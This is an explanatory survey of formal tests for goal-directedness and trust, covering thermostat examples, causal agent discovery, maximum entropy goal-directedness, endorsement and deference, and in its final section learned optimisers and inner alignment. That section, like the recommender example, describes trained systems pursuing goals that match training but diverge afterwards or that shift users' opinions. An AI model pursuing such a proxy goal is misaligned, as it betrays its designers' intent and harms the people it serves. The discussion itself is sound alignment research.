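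Suppose we record ten switchings of a thermostat. The hypothesis that it is trying to keep the room at 20–21 °C predicts each switching with probability 0.95, and the hypothesis that it switches by coin flip predicts each with probability 0.5. Each switching multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so all ten favour the goal over the coin flip by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613 to 1. But the rule "on below 20 °C" also predicts each switching with probability 0.95, so the odds between the goal and the rule never change, however long we watch.

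A prior that favours simple descriptions is one way to choose between a rule and a goal that explain the same behaviour. If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, and the rule is three bits shorter than the goal, the prior favours the rule by 8 to 1. This ratio depends on the language used for the descriptions. Orseau and colleagues point out a further problem with the most general prior of this kind, which covers every possible program. Some program translates descriptions of agents into descriptions of devices, so describing a system as an agent rather than a device can never save more bits than the length of that program. A prior that also penalises long computations weakens this limit, but it can make everything look like an agent unless it penalises agents too.

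The other way to tell whether a thermostat has the goal of a warm room or just follows the rule "switch on when the room is cold" is to intervene. We could replace the heater with a cooler that runs when the switch is on. If the thermostat has the goal and has information about the change, it should leave the cooler off when the room is cold. If it follows the rule, it will turn the cooler on. An ordinary thermostat turns it on. This result has probability 0.95 under the rule and 0.05 under the goal, so two independent results like this favour the rule by 19², or 361 to 1.

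### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention to define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. A rock may be the right size to block the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau's test can mistake such a rock for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that the test is of little use when a system has only a few possible behaviours, since describing them in terms of goals can't shorten an already short description.

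The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. The mouse should also go left if we leave the cheese as it was and change the ice so that the mouse slides to the wrong side three times out of four.

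To run the test, we need a list of variables and a way to change how each one depends on the others. The system must be able to learn about the changes, for example over repeated trials. We then proceed as follows:

1. Change one dependence, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and hold the others fixed. Note whether the system changes its rule for acting.
2. Cut the variable off from everything it affects, and repeat the change. If the system still responds, it may value the variable for its own sake. If it stops responding, the variable was only a means to something else.
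3. Cut the system's actions off from everything they affect. A system that acts for the sake of results should stop responding altogether.

The test produces a diagram that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither, and groups the decisions by agent. The mouse ignores the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so the test labels the cheese as the goal and position as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which few real systems do.

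An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt to the cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed and generally fails the test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Finding that a finished policy is not an agent is therefore little reassurance, because the policy may still do what its training favoured.

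The test can also correct mistakes about what a system is trying to influence. Some researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If the designers fitted the model to past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the model, which would change the recommender's policy. By the test, the recommender is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

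The method fails when a person and a robot share one goal, because it assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. It can also miss an agent whose actions affect its goal only by changing how another agent behaves. Its labels depend on which variables we include, so if we leave out the real goal, it can label a means to that goal as the goal.

### Measuring the strength of a goal

Both of these tests sort systems into classes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, we choose the decisions to examine and a utility function that might explain them. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, we find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents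 with the same goal and different levels of competence, and using the most random ones avoids assuming anything else about them. We then pick the one that best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG = max over these policies q of the average, under π, of log₂ q(action | situation) − log₂(1/number of actions)

For several decisions, we add up the terms. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

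The room in the earlier example needs the heater on cold nights but not on mild ones, and half of all nights are cold. A thermostat that always gets this right scores 1 bit per night. One that gets it right on 80% of cold nights and 80% of mild ones scores 0.28 bits. A heater that never turns off scores zero, although it is right half the time. A thermostat wired backwards is wrong every night but also scores 1 bit, because always being wrong is as unlikely to happen by chance as always being right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than random.

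Unlike the earlier measure based on utility, MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, because doubling them all leaves the set of policies unchanged. It is also zero for goals about anything the system can't affect. Another theorem shows that if a system can influence next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. We therefore don't have to wait a week to find evidence that it has a goal.

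If we don't know the goal, we can search through a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world, where an agent had to walk to a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the official goal also fell, because an easier goal makes success weaker evidence of trying. But the highest score over all goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those.

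A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the stuck heater counts as perfectly goal-directed towards being on. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. The score also depends on the situations that arise. If every night were cold, the stuck heater would score as highly as the working thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, since a low score may only mean that we didn't measure the variable the system's goal concerns.

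### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor and colleagues show how far this problem extends. Their formalism starts from a system's complete policy, which specifies how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They then consider imaginary environments that respond to the system's actions and sometimes produce a success signal the system can't see. If the policy maximises the chance of at least one success in one of these environments, we may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success. The formalism outputs the set of all environments that meet this condition.

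McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some environment. To construct one, they choose an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. A thermostat is uniquely optimal if failing to switch on below 20 °C makes its goal unattainable, and a heater that is stuck on is uniquely optimal if switching off does the same. We therefore can't identify agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. They doubt that such contrived attributions are ever useful, but their formalism can't yet rank better attributions above them. They suspect that doing so will involve limits on memory and computation.

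The formalism also shows that we can't infer a system's beliefs without assuming something about its goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9 it has already succeeded without knowing it and is in room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has failed and is in room Y, where action B would bring the first. It can't tell the rooms apart. B is the better choice because it guarantees at least one success, while A leaves the probability at 0.9. An onlooker who thinks the system wants to succeed now would conclude from its choice of B that it believes it is in Y, although the probability of being in Y is only 0.1.

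One response is to examine a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does this using POMDPs, decision problems in which the agent can't observe the whole state of the world. It treats a system as solving a POMDP if its internal states change as beliefs about the hidden part should and its actions are optimal given those beliefs. A system with the right behaviour can therefore fail if its internal states change in the wrong way.

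### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyse the problem for people, whose planning is far from perfect. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. Four that fit the thermostat are:

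| What it wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| The room at 20–21 °C | Chooses the best action for its goal |
| The room at any other temperature | Chooses the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | Switches on below 20 °C, whatever its goal |
| To switch on below 20 °C, for its own sake | Chooses the most rewarding action at each moment |

With no restriction on the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. An assistant that tries to help someone by observing her could therefore do very badly. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

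Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is not the simplest. Suppose a person's policy takes a million bits to describe. Any pair that produces the policy also takes at least about a million bits, because a short program can compute the policy from the pair. But we can build pairs like the last two in the table from the policy with only a few extra bits, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second row, also adds only a few bits, so we can't use a simplicity prior to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

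They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones. It has to specify her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind when someone asks the questions in a different order. This part of the argument is much weaker for a thermostat, because "it wants a warm room and chooses well" is already short, but the problem of the reversed pair still applies.

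Watching more behaviour doesn't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The causal test doesn't solve it on its own either, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst action for its goal would respond to the ice just as a cheese-loving mouse does. Kenton and colleagues exclude such a mouse by assuming that agents optimise.

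We can infer a goal from behaviour if we make an assumption about the planner, the process that chooses actions given a goal. Suppose a thermostat chooses the better action for its goal with probability 0.95. Each time it switches correctly for warming the room, that behaviour is 19 times more likely if it wants a warm room than if it wants the opposite. Ten correct switchings are 19¹⁰, or about six trillion, times more likely. Researchers often assume that people similarly choose better options more often but make random errors. However, people's errors are often systematic, so under this assumption someone who keeps failing to save money would appear not to want savings.

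Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and we can't learn them from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. We can also ask whether we would make the system's choices if we were pursuing the supposed goal, which is roughly what Demski calls control endorsement. For a manufactured device, it also helps to know how it was built or selected, although a trained system may acquire a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

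### Goal-directedness in language models

A language model may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to distinguish these explanations by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities. For example, suppose a model's results on the separate parts of a task imply that it could score 90 out of 100 on the whole task, but it scores only 60. The 30-point shortfall would count against its goal-directedness, but the 10 points beyond its abilities wouldn't.

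The evaluation tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and found in early 2025 that most of them were not fully goal-directed. The companies have since released much more capable models, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The method also assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can combine the parts. If combining them is a separate skill, some of the apparent lack of goal-directedness is a lack of capability.

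*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) relies more on intervention. It first checks that an agent has the basic capabilities, then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. Changes that didn't alter the difficulty had little effect on the agent's behaviour, and it coped well with goals that were only a means to another goal. This is some evidence against a memorised routine, which would tend to fail when the environment changes. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect the agent, so it may have been pursuing only roughly the goal in its instructions.

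The evaluation also uses probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to test whether that activity contains information about the goal before and after the model reasons about what to do. Finding this information would not show that the model uses it. Similarly, a thermostat's sensor carries information about a lamp that plays no part in the thermostat's task. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change it inside the model and see whether the model's actions change.

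*On Goal-Models* suggests another reason to examine a system's internal structure when attributing goals to it. The essay favours an account in which there is a distance between a belief and a goal, and a system can move towards its goal. A utility function doesn't provide this. If the wanted temperature band has utility 1 and every other band 0, a room at 17 °C is no better than one at 10 °C, but a thermostat set to 20 °C is 3 degrees from its target in one case and 10 in the other. The essay also objects to defining a model of the world only by the observations it generates. It compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which is technically true but leaves out how the parliament arrives at them. The same objection applies to defining a goal only by the actions it predicts. Two parliaments might pass identical laws for years, one by debate and the other by copying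 a neighbouring country, but we would expect their laws to differ once the neighbour passed a foolish one.

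## Testing whether you endorse a system's choices

If we think we know a system's goal, we can ask whether we would copy its choices if we had that goal. The answer depends on what we already know, so one person may copy a thermostat that another ignores. In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) uses this question to define what it means to see something as an agent. He builds the definition in steps, starting with beliefs.

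### From beliefs to choices

Let P₁ be an observer's probabilities and P₂ the system's. The observer belief-endorses the system about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

for every p that the system might give. In words, if she learned that the system gives X a probability of p, she would give it the same probability.

For example, suppose two people think a tossed coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and then one of them looks at it. If he is now 99% sure it landed heads, the other would become 99% sure too if she learned this, because she knows how his belief came to depend on the coin. She needn't think he is infallible. He doesn't endorse her belief in return, since learning that she is still at 50% wouldn't change his mind.

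The quotation marks show that the system's belief is an event in the observer's own picture of the world, such as a display showing "90%". She has to translate this event into a probability before she can adopt it. Suppose a manufacturer swaps two labels, so that the display shows "90% cold" when the room is almost certainly warm. An observer may endorse the display if she reads this as "90% warm", but not if she takes the label literally. Comparing two people's probabilities mathematically can't settle whether one should endorse the other, because that depends on how those probabilities are connected to the world. A commenter on the essay thought placing one agent's beliefs inside another's model was the right idea but the hard part. Demski agreed that some translation is necessary, and compared it to Gödel's method of encoding statements about arithmetic as numbers.

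Expectation endorsement extends the definition from probabilities to estimates of any quantity V:

E₁(V | "E₂(V) = x") = x.

If the system expects a low of 3 °C tonight, the observer would expect 3 °C as well. Belief endorsement is the special case where V is 1 when X is true and 0 when it is false, because the expected value of V is then the probability of X.

Estimates are a poor guide to choices, however. Suppose there is a prize behind one of three doors, and V is the number of the winning door. A system whose estimate of V is 2 may assign all its probability to door 2, spread it evenly over all three doors, or rule out door 2 and split it evenly between doors 1 and 3. An observer who adopted this estimate still wouldn't know which door to open.

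Demski therefore compares choices directly. A choice function C takes a set of options A, a goal U and an agent's beliefs, and outputs one option. It represents whatever method the agent uses, which might be argmax for a short list of options and simulated annealing for a long one. In an earlier version of the essay, the observer always used argmax, which gave her unlimited computing power. Suppose a program searches for a good school timetable. An observer with unlimited computing power would already know the best timetable, so she would copy the program's choice only if it was equally good. But an observer who could try only a hundred timetables would copy the choice of a program that had tried a million.

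With choice functions, the condition for endorsement becomes

C₁(A, U | "C₂(A, U) = a") = a,

where C₁ uses the observer's beliefs and C₂ the system's. The observer first conditions her beliefs on the system's choice and then makes her own. Both use the same goal U, which she has attributed to the system and which need not be hers.

If U depends only on the chosen option, the formula defines selection endorsement. For example, someone who can't work out the square root of two would take the number in a working square-root program's memory as her own answer. If U also depends on the state of the wider world, the same formula defines control endorsement, Demski's formal version of the intentional stance. An observer who control-endorses a system sees it as an agent pursuing U, using her own beliefs as the baseline.

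Demski calls endorsement "absolute" when U is the observer's own utility function. A chess player may not want her opponent's moves to succeed, but if she thinks they are an excellent way to beat her, she gives them control endorsement. Absolute endorsement is closer to what we need before handing a decision to a system, although people can be mistaken about what they endorse.

### A thermostat that is right nine times in ten

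Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and the observer can't tell which. The thermostat's sensor is right 90% of the time in either case. She considers the goal of heating the room only when it is cold, with utility 1 for the right setting and 0 for the wrong one. If the thermostat turns the heater on, Bayes' rule gives

P(cold | on) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

"On" then has expected utility 0.9 and "off" has 0.1, so she would also turn the heater on. By the same calculation, she would turn it off when the thermostat does. She therefore control-endorses the thermostat for this goal.

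The test also excludes the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because an observer who wanted the wrong temperature would do the opposite of what this thermostat does. Her own way of choosing provides the assumption about planning that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

An observer who endorses a system for one goal may not endorse it for a similar one. Suppose leaving a cold room unheated risks a burst pipe, at an expected cost of 20, while heating a warm room wastes fuel worth 1. When the thermostat turns the heater off, there is a 10% chance that the room is cold. Leaving the heater off then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while turning it on has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The observer would turn it on, so she doesn't endorse the thermostat for the goal of keeping these costs down, even though its sensor is as accurate as before.

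### Accuracy as the goal

Belief endorsement is a special case of control endorsement in which the choice is a probability to report and the goal is accuracy. To make accuracy a goal, we need a scoring rule, which gives each report a score that depends on what turns out to be true. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's actual probability always has a higher expected score than reporting anything else.

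One such rule gives a report of p a score of −(1 − p)² if the room is cold and −p² if it is warm. Suppose the observer has learned that the thermostat indicates cold, so her probability of cold is 0.9. A report of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.09, compared with −0.10 for a report of 1 and −0.25 for a report of 0.5, so she does best by reporting her actual probability. Without the squares, the rule would not be proper, because a report of 1 would have an expected score of −0.10 and a report of 0.9 only −0.18, so she would do better to exaggerate.

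If the thermostat has a display that shows "90%" when its sensor indicates cold, the observer would report 90% as well, so she endorses the display for the goal of accuracy about the cold. On Demski's account, we see a state as having meaning when we endorse it in this way. This connects endorsement to his version of teleosemantics, because the observer sees the display as optimised to be accurate.

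The formula by itself seems too broad, though. Someone who learns that a reliable thermostat's dial is at 20 °C would expect the room to be at 20 °C. By the formula, she endorses the dial as an estimate of the temperature, although the dial doesn't measure it. An observer who knows that the heater is broken would still rely on the sensor but not on the dial, so we can distinguish the two by switching to her perspective.

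### Comparing two devices

So far endorsement is a matter of yes or no, whereas optimisation power comes in degrees. Demski recovers a kind of ranking by asking what the observer would do if she learned two choices. She endorses W given V if, whenever V = x and W = y,

argmaxₐ E₁(U(ω, a) | V = x, W = y) = y.

In other words, she would make the same choice as W even after learning V's.

Suppose there is also a gauge in the room that is right 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the thermostat's. If the thermostat indicates cold and the gauge indicates warm, then

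P(cold) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

The observer would follow the gauge and leave the heater off. She would also follow the gauge if the two disagreed the other way, so she endorses the gauge given the thermostat but not the thermostat given the gauge. This ranking applies to choices, not beliefs. The probability of cold would be 0.05 based on the gauge alone and 0.9 based on the thermostat alone, and after learning both she adopts neither number.

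Demski expected this ranking to be transitive but had not checked, and a commenter found a counterexample. A hidden coin is equally likely to show 0 or 1, and the observer wants to match it. She can learn the choices of three advisers:

- Z looks at the coin and names the right side, except for one time in 100.
- Y does the same but is wrong one time in four, independently of Z.
- X says 1 if Z is wrong and 0 if Z is right.

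If she hears Y and Z, she always follows Z, who is about 97% likely to be right even when they disagree. If she hears X and Y, she follows Y, because X gives her no information about the coin or about Y's mistakes. But if she hears X and Z, she does the opposite of what Z says whenever X says 1, which happens one time in 100. So she endorses Z given Y, and Y given X, but not Z given X.

Excluding advisers like X, who is useless as a guide to the coin, doesn't avoid the problem, because the failure remains if X is very slightly better than chance. For example, X could also say 1 on one in a thousand of the occasions when Z is right and the coin shows 1.

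The commenter adapted the example to beliefs by making Y and Z each wrong a quarter of the time. Y now reports a probability of 0.75 or 0.25. A new adviser, A, combines the guesses of Y and Z using Bayes' rule, and reports 0.5 if they disagree and 0.9 or 0.1 if they agree (the commenter's 15/16 and 1/16 are a slip that doesn't affect the argument). The observer endorses A given Y, and Y given X. But if A reports 0.9 and X reveals that Z is wrong, then Y must be wrong too, because the two agreed, and she becomes certain of the outcome to which A gave a probability of 0.1.

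Demski found the example interesting and wondered whether another measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. The commenter suggested assuming that the advisers carry no information about one another, but thought this probably meant assuming independence, which seemed too strong. A simpler option is to rank the advisers by the expected utility of relying on each one alone, which is 0.99 for Z, 0.75 for Y and 0.5 for X. This ranking is transitive because it orders the advisers by a number, but it ignores how they work together, and X and Z together reveal the coin every time. X is like a fault light on a gauge, which can't replace the gauge but shows when not to follow it.

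### Deferring to an expert

Belief endorsement has the same form as the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. The principle requires people to endorse their own future beliefs. Demski studies endorsement in general and doesn't claim that anyone must endorse her own future beliefs. Someone who plans to be drunk at midnight, for example, shouldn't endorse now whatever she will believe then.

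Philosophers have proposed similar principles for deferring to experts, which Haim Gaifman discussed in 1988. Gallow gives the example of David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which you should give something a probability of n if you learn that its objective chance is n, unless you have some extraordinary kind of evidence.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that exact agreement is too strict a requirement. Suppose a display gives a 90% chance of cold on every cold night and a 20% chance on every warm night. An observer who knows this and sees "90%" will be certain that the night is cold, so she doesn't belief-endorse the display. Yet if she starts at 50%, the display's figure is always closer to the truth than hers. They disagree because the display shows "90%" on all cold nights and no others, so a 90% chance of cold implies only a 90% chance that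 it is showing "90%", while anyone who has read the display is certain that it is. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest because it is not certain that its own opinions are the expert's, just as a well-informed person may doubt that she is the one to listen to.

A popular repair, New Reflection, has the observer adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning its own opinions, but this is too weak. Suppose a different display gives a 20% chance of cold on cold nights and an 80% chance on warm ones. Updating its probabilities on the fact that it is showing "20%" makes cold certain. The observer would conclude the same, so she satisfies New Reflection. But if she let the display choose between one-dollar bets on cold and warm, she would lose a dollar every night, while choosing for herself would break even on average.

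Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E₁(X | E₂(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the observer learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate will be at least t. She doesn't trust the second display, but she totally trusts the first, because learning that it gives cold a probability of at least 0.9 raises her own probability to 1.

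Their central theorem is that an observer totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities determine the choice as by picking any option herself. She compares the two by her own payoffs, before learning the expert's opinions.

An example illustrates one half of the proof. Suppose the highest chance of cold a display ever shows is 90%, but only 70% of the nights on which it shows "90%" are cold. This violates Total Trust. Offer the observer a choice between a ticket that pays $1 if the night is cold and a sure 80 cents. When the display shows "90%", the ticket is the better choice by the display's probabilities, but it is worth only 70 cents to her. If every other figure is below 80%, she would do better to take the 80 cents every night than to follow the display. If some other figures are above 80%, the ticket's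 value on those nights must be checked as well. The general proof avoids this complication by setting the sure payment so close to the threshold that no other estimate falls in between, which gives a choice like this one for any failure of trust.

A commenter on Demski's essay argued that Total Trust is the notion he wants, because it means being willing to hand over all decisions to someone with the same preferences. Control endorsement tests whether the observer would change a choice after hearing it, while Total Trust tests whether she would hand over the choice beforehand. The two tests agree when there are only two options, because an observer who would reverse every "off" can leave the heater on instead of delegating. With more options, control endorsement is stricter. If the choice is which probability to report, the observer would rather use the first display's report than her own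 50%, but on seeing "90%" she would change it to 100%. Total Trust is therefore the better test for deciding whether to delegate, and control endorsement is better for deciding whether to leave a particular choice alone.

An observer can trust an expert about every individual proposition and still not want to delegate a decision to the expert. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, to which the observer assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. If she learned that the expert was confident of any proposition, she would become confident of it too. Suppose she is offered a bet that wins 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. Whichever case is actual, the expert's probabilities give the bet an expected value between 0.3 and 6.9, so the expert would accept it. The observer's probabilities give it an expected value of 0.17 × 29 − 0.56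 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26, so she would decline it. This is why Total Trust covers all quantities and not only propositions.

An observer totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as hers on every strictly proper measure of accuracy. The condition has to cover every such measure because Dorst and colleagues found cases in which the observer expects the expert to do better on squared error, the most familiar measure, but still doesn't totally trust the expert. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the result from single quantities to measures that summarise accuracy over all quantities at once.

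Trust is easy to check when there are only two possibilities. Suppose a display shows one probability of cold on cold nights and a lower one on warm nights. The observer totally trusts it if and only if her own probability of cold lies between the two. An observer who thinks that 95% of nights are cold therefore doesn't totally trust a display that shows only "90%" or "20%". She would pay 92 cents for the $1 ticket, but following the display would mean always refusing it at that price, because both figures are below 92%. She can still learn with certainty whether the night is cold by reading the display, so she can find it extremely informative without letting it decide for her.

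### One question, or one observer's goals

We usually defer to others only on some questions. We might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) shows that this limited trust can justify delegating a kind of decision to an agent even if we would sometimes overrule him. In its example, an observer thinks rain has a 50% chance, and someone will offer her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. An agent gives rain either 60% or 40%, and she thinks he is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if he says 60% and certainly not if he says 40%. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting him decide whether to take the bet. But if the price were 90 cents and she learned that he gives rain 60%, she would want the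 bet and he would refuse it.

The agent in that example has the same goals as the observer. When goals may differ, the requirements for handing over every decision are much stricter, and in practice they amount to near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and utilities, and make some further assumptions about the range of available acts. They prove that an observer will prefer to let him make every decision only if learning his beliefs and utilities would bring her preferences between acts into line with his. She must also be at least as confident in one event as in another whenever he finds the first more probable.

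On a narrower task, an observer can endorse a system's choices even if its goals differ from hers. Suppose a landlord, who pays for fuel, sets a thermostat to heat a room only if the probability of cold is above 0.7. The tenant would heat it above 0.5. If the sensor's readings always put the probability at either 0.9 or 0.1, the thermostat does what the tenant would do, and she absolutely endorses its choices. With a better sensor that sometimes put the probability at 0.6, she would heat the room and the thermostat would not. Her endorsement with the first sensor was no evidence that the thermostat shared her goals, because no reading fell between the two thresholds. Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent may also face different decisions from the ones the observer would have faced, so she needs to consider which decisions will arise as well as how well the agent handles them.

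### Systems that do worse than the observer

In his summary of the account, Demski writes: "We perceive agency when something is better at doing something than us". The thermostat that is right 90% of the time fits this claim fairly well:

| What the observer knows | How often she is right without it | When she copies the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Half of nights are cold | 50% | Always |
| Half of nights are cold, and what the 95% gauge indicates | 95% | When the gauge agrees |
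| 19 nights in 20 are cold | 95% | When it turns the heater on |

In the last row, the probability of cold is still about 0.68 after the thermostat turns the heater off, so she would turn it on again.

The claim is less convincing as an account of agency. One commenter objected that children are clearly agents, although an adult does nearly everything more competently. Another pointed out that a strong chess player wouldn't endorse a weaker player's moves, even if a third person would. If the test covers every choice, even a player who usually beats the observer fails after one blunder that she can spot, because she wouldn't copy that move.

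Demski replied that children surprise adults often enough in pursuing their own goals that they frequently count as agents by his definition. He added that when a child or an animal doesn't count, we can switch to an observer with less time, memory or data. For example, the strong player can ask what she would think of a move if she had only ten seconds to consider it, and the person with the gauge can judge the thermostat by what she believed before she read the gauge. More generally, Demski suggests that observers should judge agency from their prior beliefs, and that we should consider many different observers, including ones with limited computing power.

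A commenter added that it matters how detailed the choices are. An adult can pick up a cup better than a small child can. But if she had to choose the angle of each of the child's joints, the force in each muscle or the timing of each nerve signal, she would do far worse than the child does. At that level of detail, she has good reason to copy the child's choices.

These replies make the definition fit children and animals, but if we may weaken the observer as much as we like, she will also endorse many things that are not agents. Someone lost on a dark hillside who wants to reach the valley could do well to follow a stream. She would control-endorse the stream's route for the goal of getting down, though few people would call a stream an agent. Similarly, a commenter noted that we can predict that mountains will wear down without knowing any chemistry, which resembles endorsement even though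 a mountain has no beliefs. In the commenter's view, the definition assumes that a system has beliefs and takes actions, and then explains what it is to endorse them.

Endorsement shows that a system's choices serve a goal better than a given observer's own choices would. Showing whether the goal explains those choices requires the tests from the previous section. A walker who wants to get downhill may do well to follow a stream, but the stream would still run down if she needed to reach a hut uphill. A finding of endorsement should state the goal, the options and what the observer knows, since changing any of these can reverse the finding.

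### Conditioning, updating and what remains unproved

All of these definitions use conditional probabilities, which describe what the observer expects to conclude on learning something. Demski compares a conditional probability to a plan for changing one's mind, which one may not follow. A smoker may judge today that she should accept her doctor's advice, whatever it is, and then dismiss it when she hears it. Demski would say that she endorsed the doctor's judgement but didn't defer to it, because he reserves "deference" for what people do when they actually learn something. Deference matters more to an engineer deciding whether an operator can safely supervise a device, and the engineer would have to observe the operator at work to assess it.

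Demski considers it essential that endorsement is asymmetric. If we could endorse only people who already shared our opinions, we could never improve ours by listening to anyone. A commenter found it simpler to think of endorsement as agreement between two sets of probabilities, but agreement is symmetric.

Division by zero can still arise if the observer is certain that the thermostat won't turn the heater on. Demski prefers to follow the philosopher Alan Hájek, who treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. For example, we can sensibly ask how likely a meteor is to hit land given that it hits the equator, even though the chance of hitting exactly that line is zero. Hájek's approach allows the observer to have a view about choices she is certain the system won't make, but it doesn't tell her what that view should be.

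The largest gap is still the lack of a representation theorem that derives the observer's beliefs instead of assuming them. The theorem about trust doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes probabilities for both the observer and the expert, and payoffs for the observer. Neither Demski nor Dorst and colleagues have proved a representation theorem for endorsement, which would have to explain how a physical system comes to have the beliefs it needs to endorse anything.

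## Finding out whether a trained network contains its own optimiser

An observer can endorse every choice a network makes during training and still be wrong to rely on it later, because two goals may lead to the same choices in training and different ones elsewhere. The risk is greatest if the network contains an optimiser, which could find new ways to reach the wrong goal. Programmers don't usually build in such an optimiser deliberately, so anyone who suspects that a network contains one has to look for it.

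### Two optimisers and two objectives

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. Programmers choose an objective, and a training process such as gradient descent searches for neural network parameters that score well on it. This process is the base optimiser. If the resulting network also runs an optimisation algorithm, it is a learned optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The term describes the kind of algorithm the network itself runs, not a smaller agent inside it.

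"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. For example, training optimises a network to sort photographs into categories, but the network generally does not optimise anything when it sorts them.

The factory that tries out 1,024 thermostat designs is a base optimiser. The thermostat it chooses only compares a reading with two numbers, so it is not a learned optimiser. A thermostat that simulated 256 heating schedules every evening and followed the best would be a learned optimiser if the simulation came from the factory's trials rather than from an engineer.

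Inner alignment is agreement between a learned optimiser's objective and the base objective, and outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors earns the same reward in training as one that searches for routes to red things. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the first network still reaches the doors, but the second navigates just as skilfully to the red objects. Inner alignment failed in the second network, although outer alignment held because the reward was the right one.

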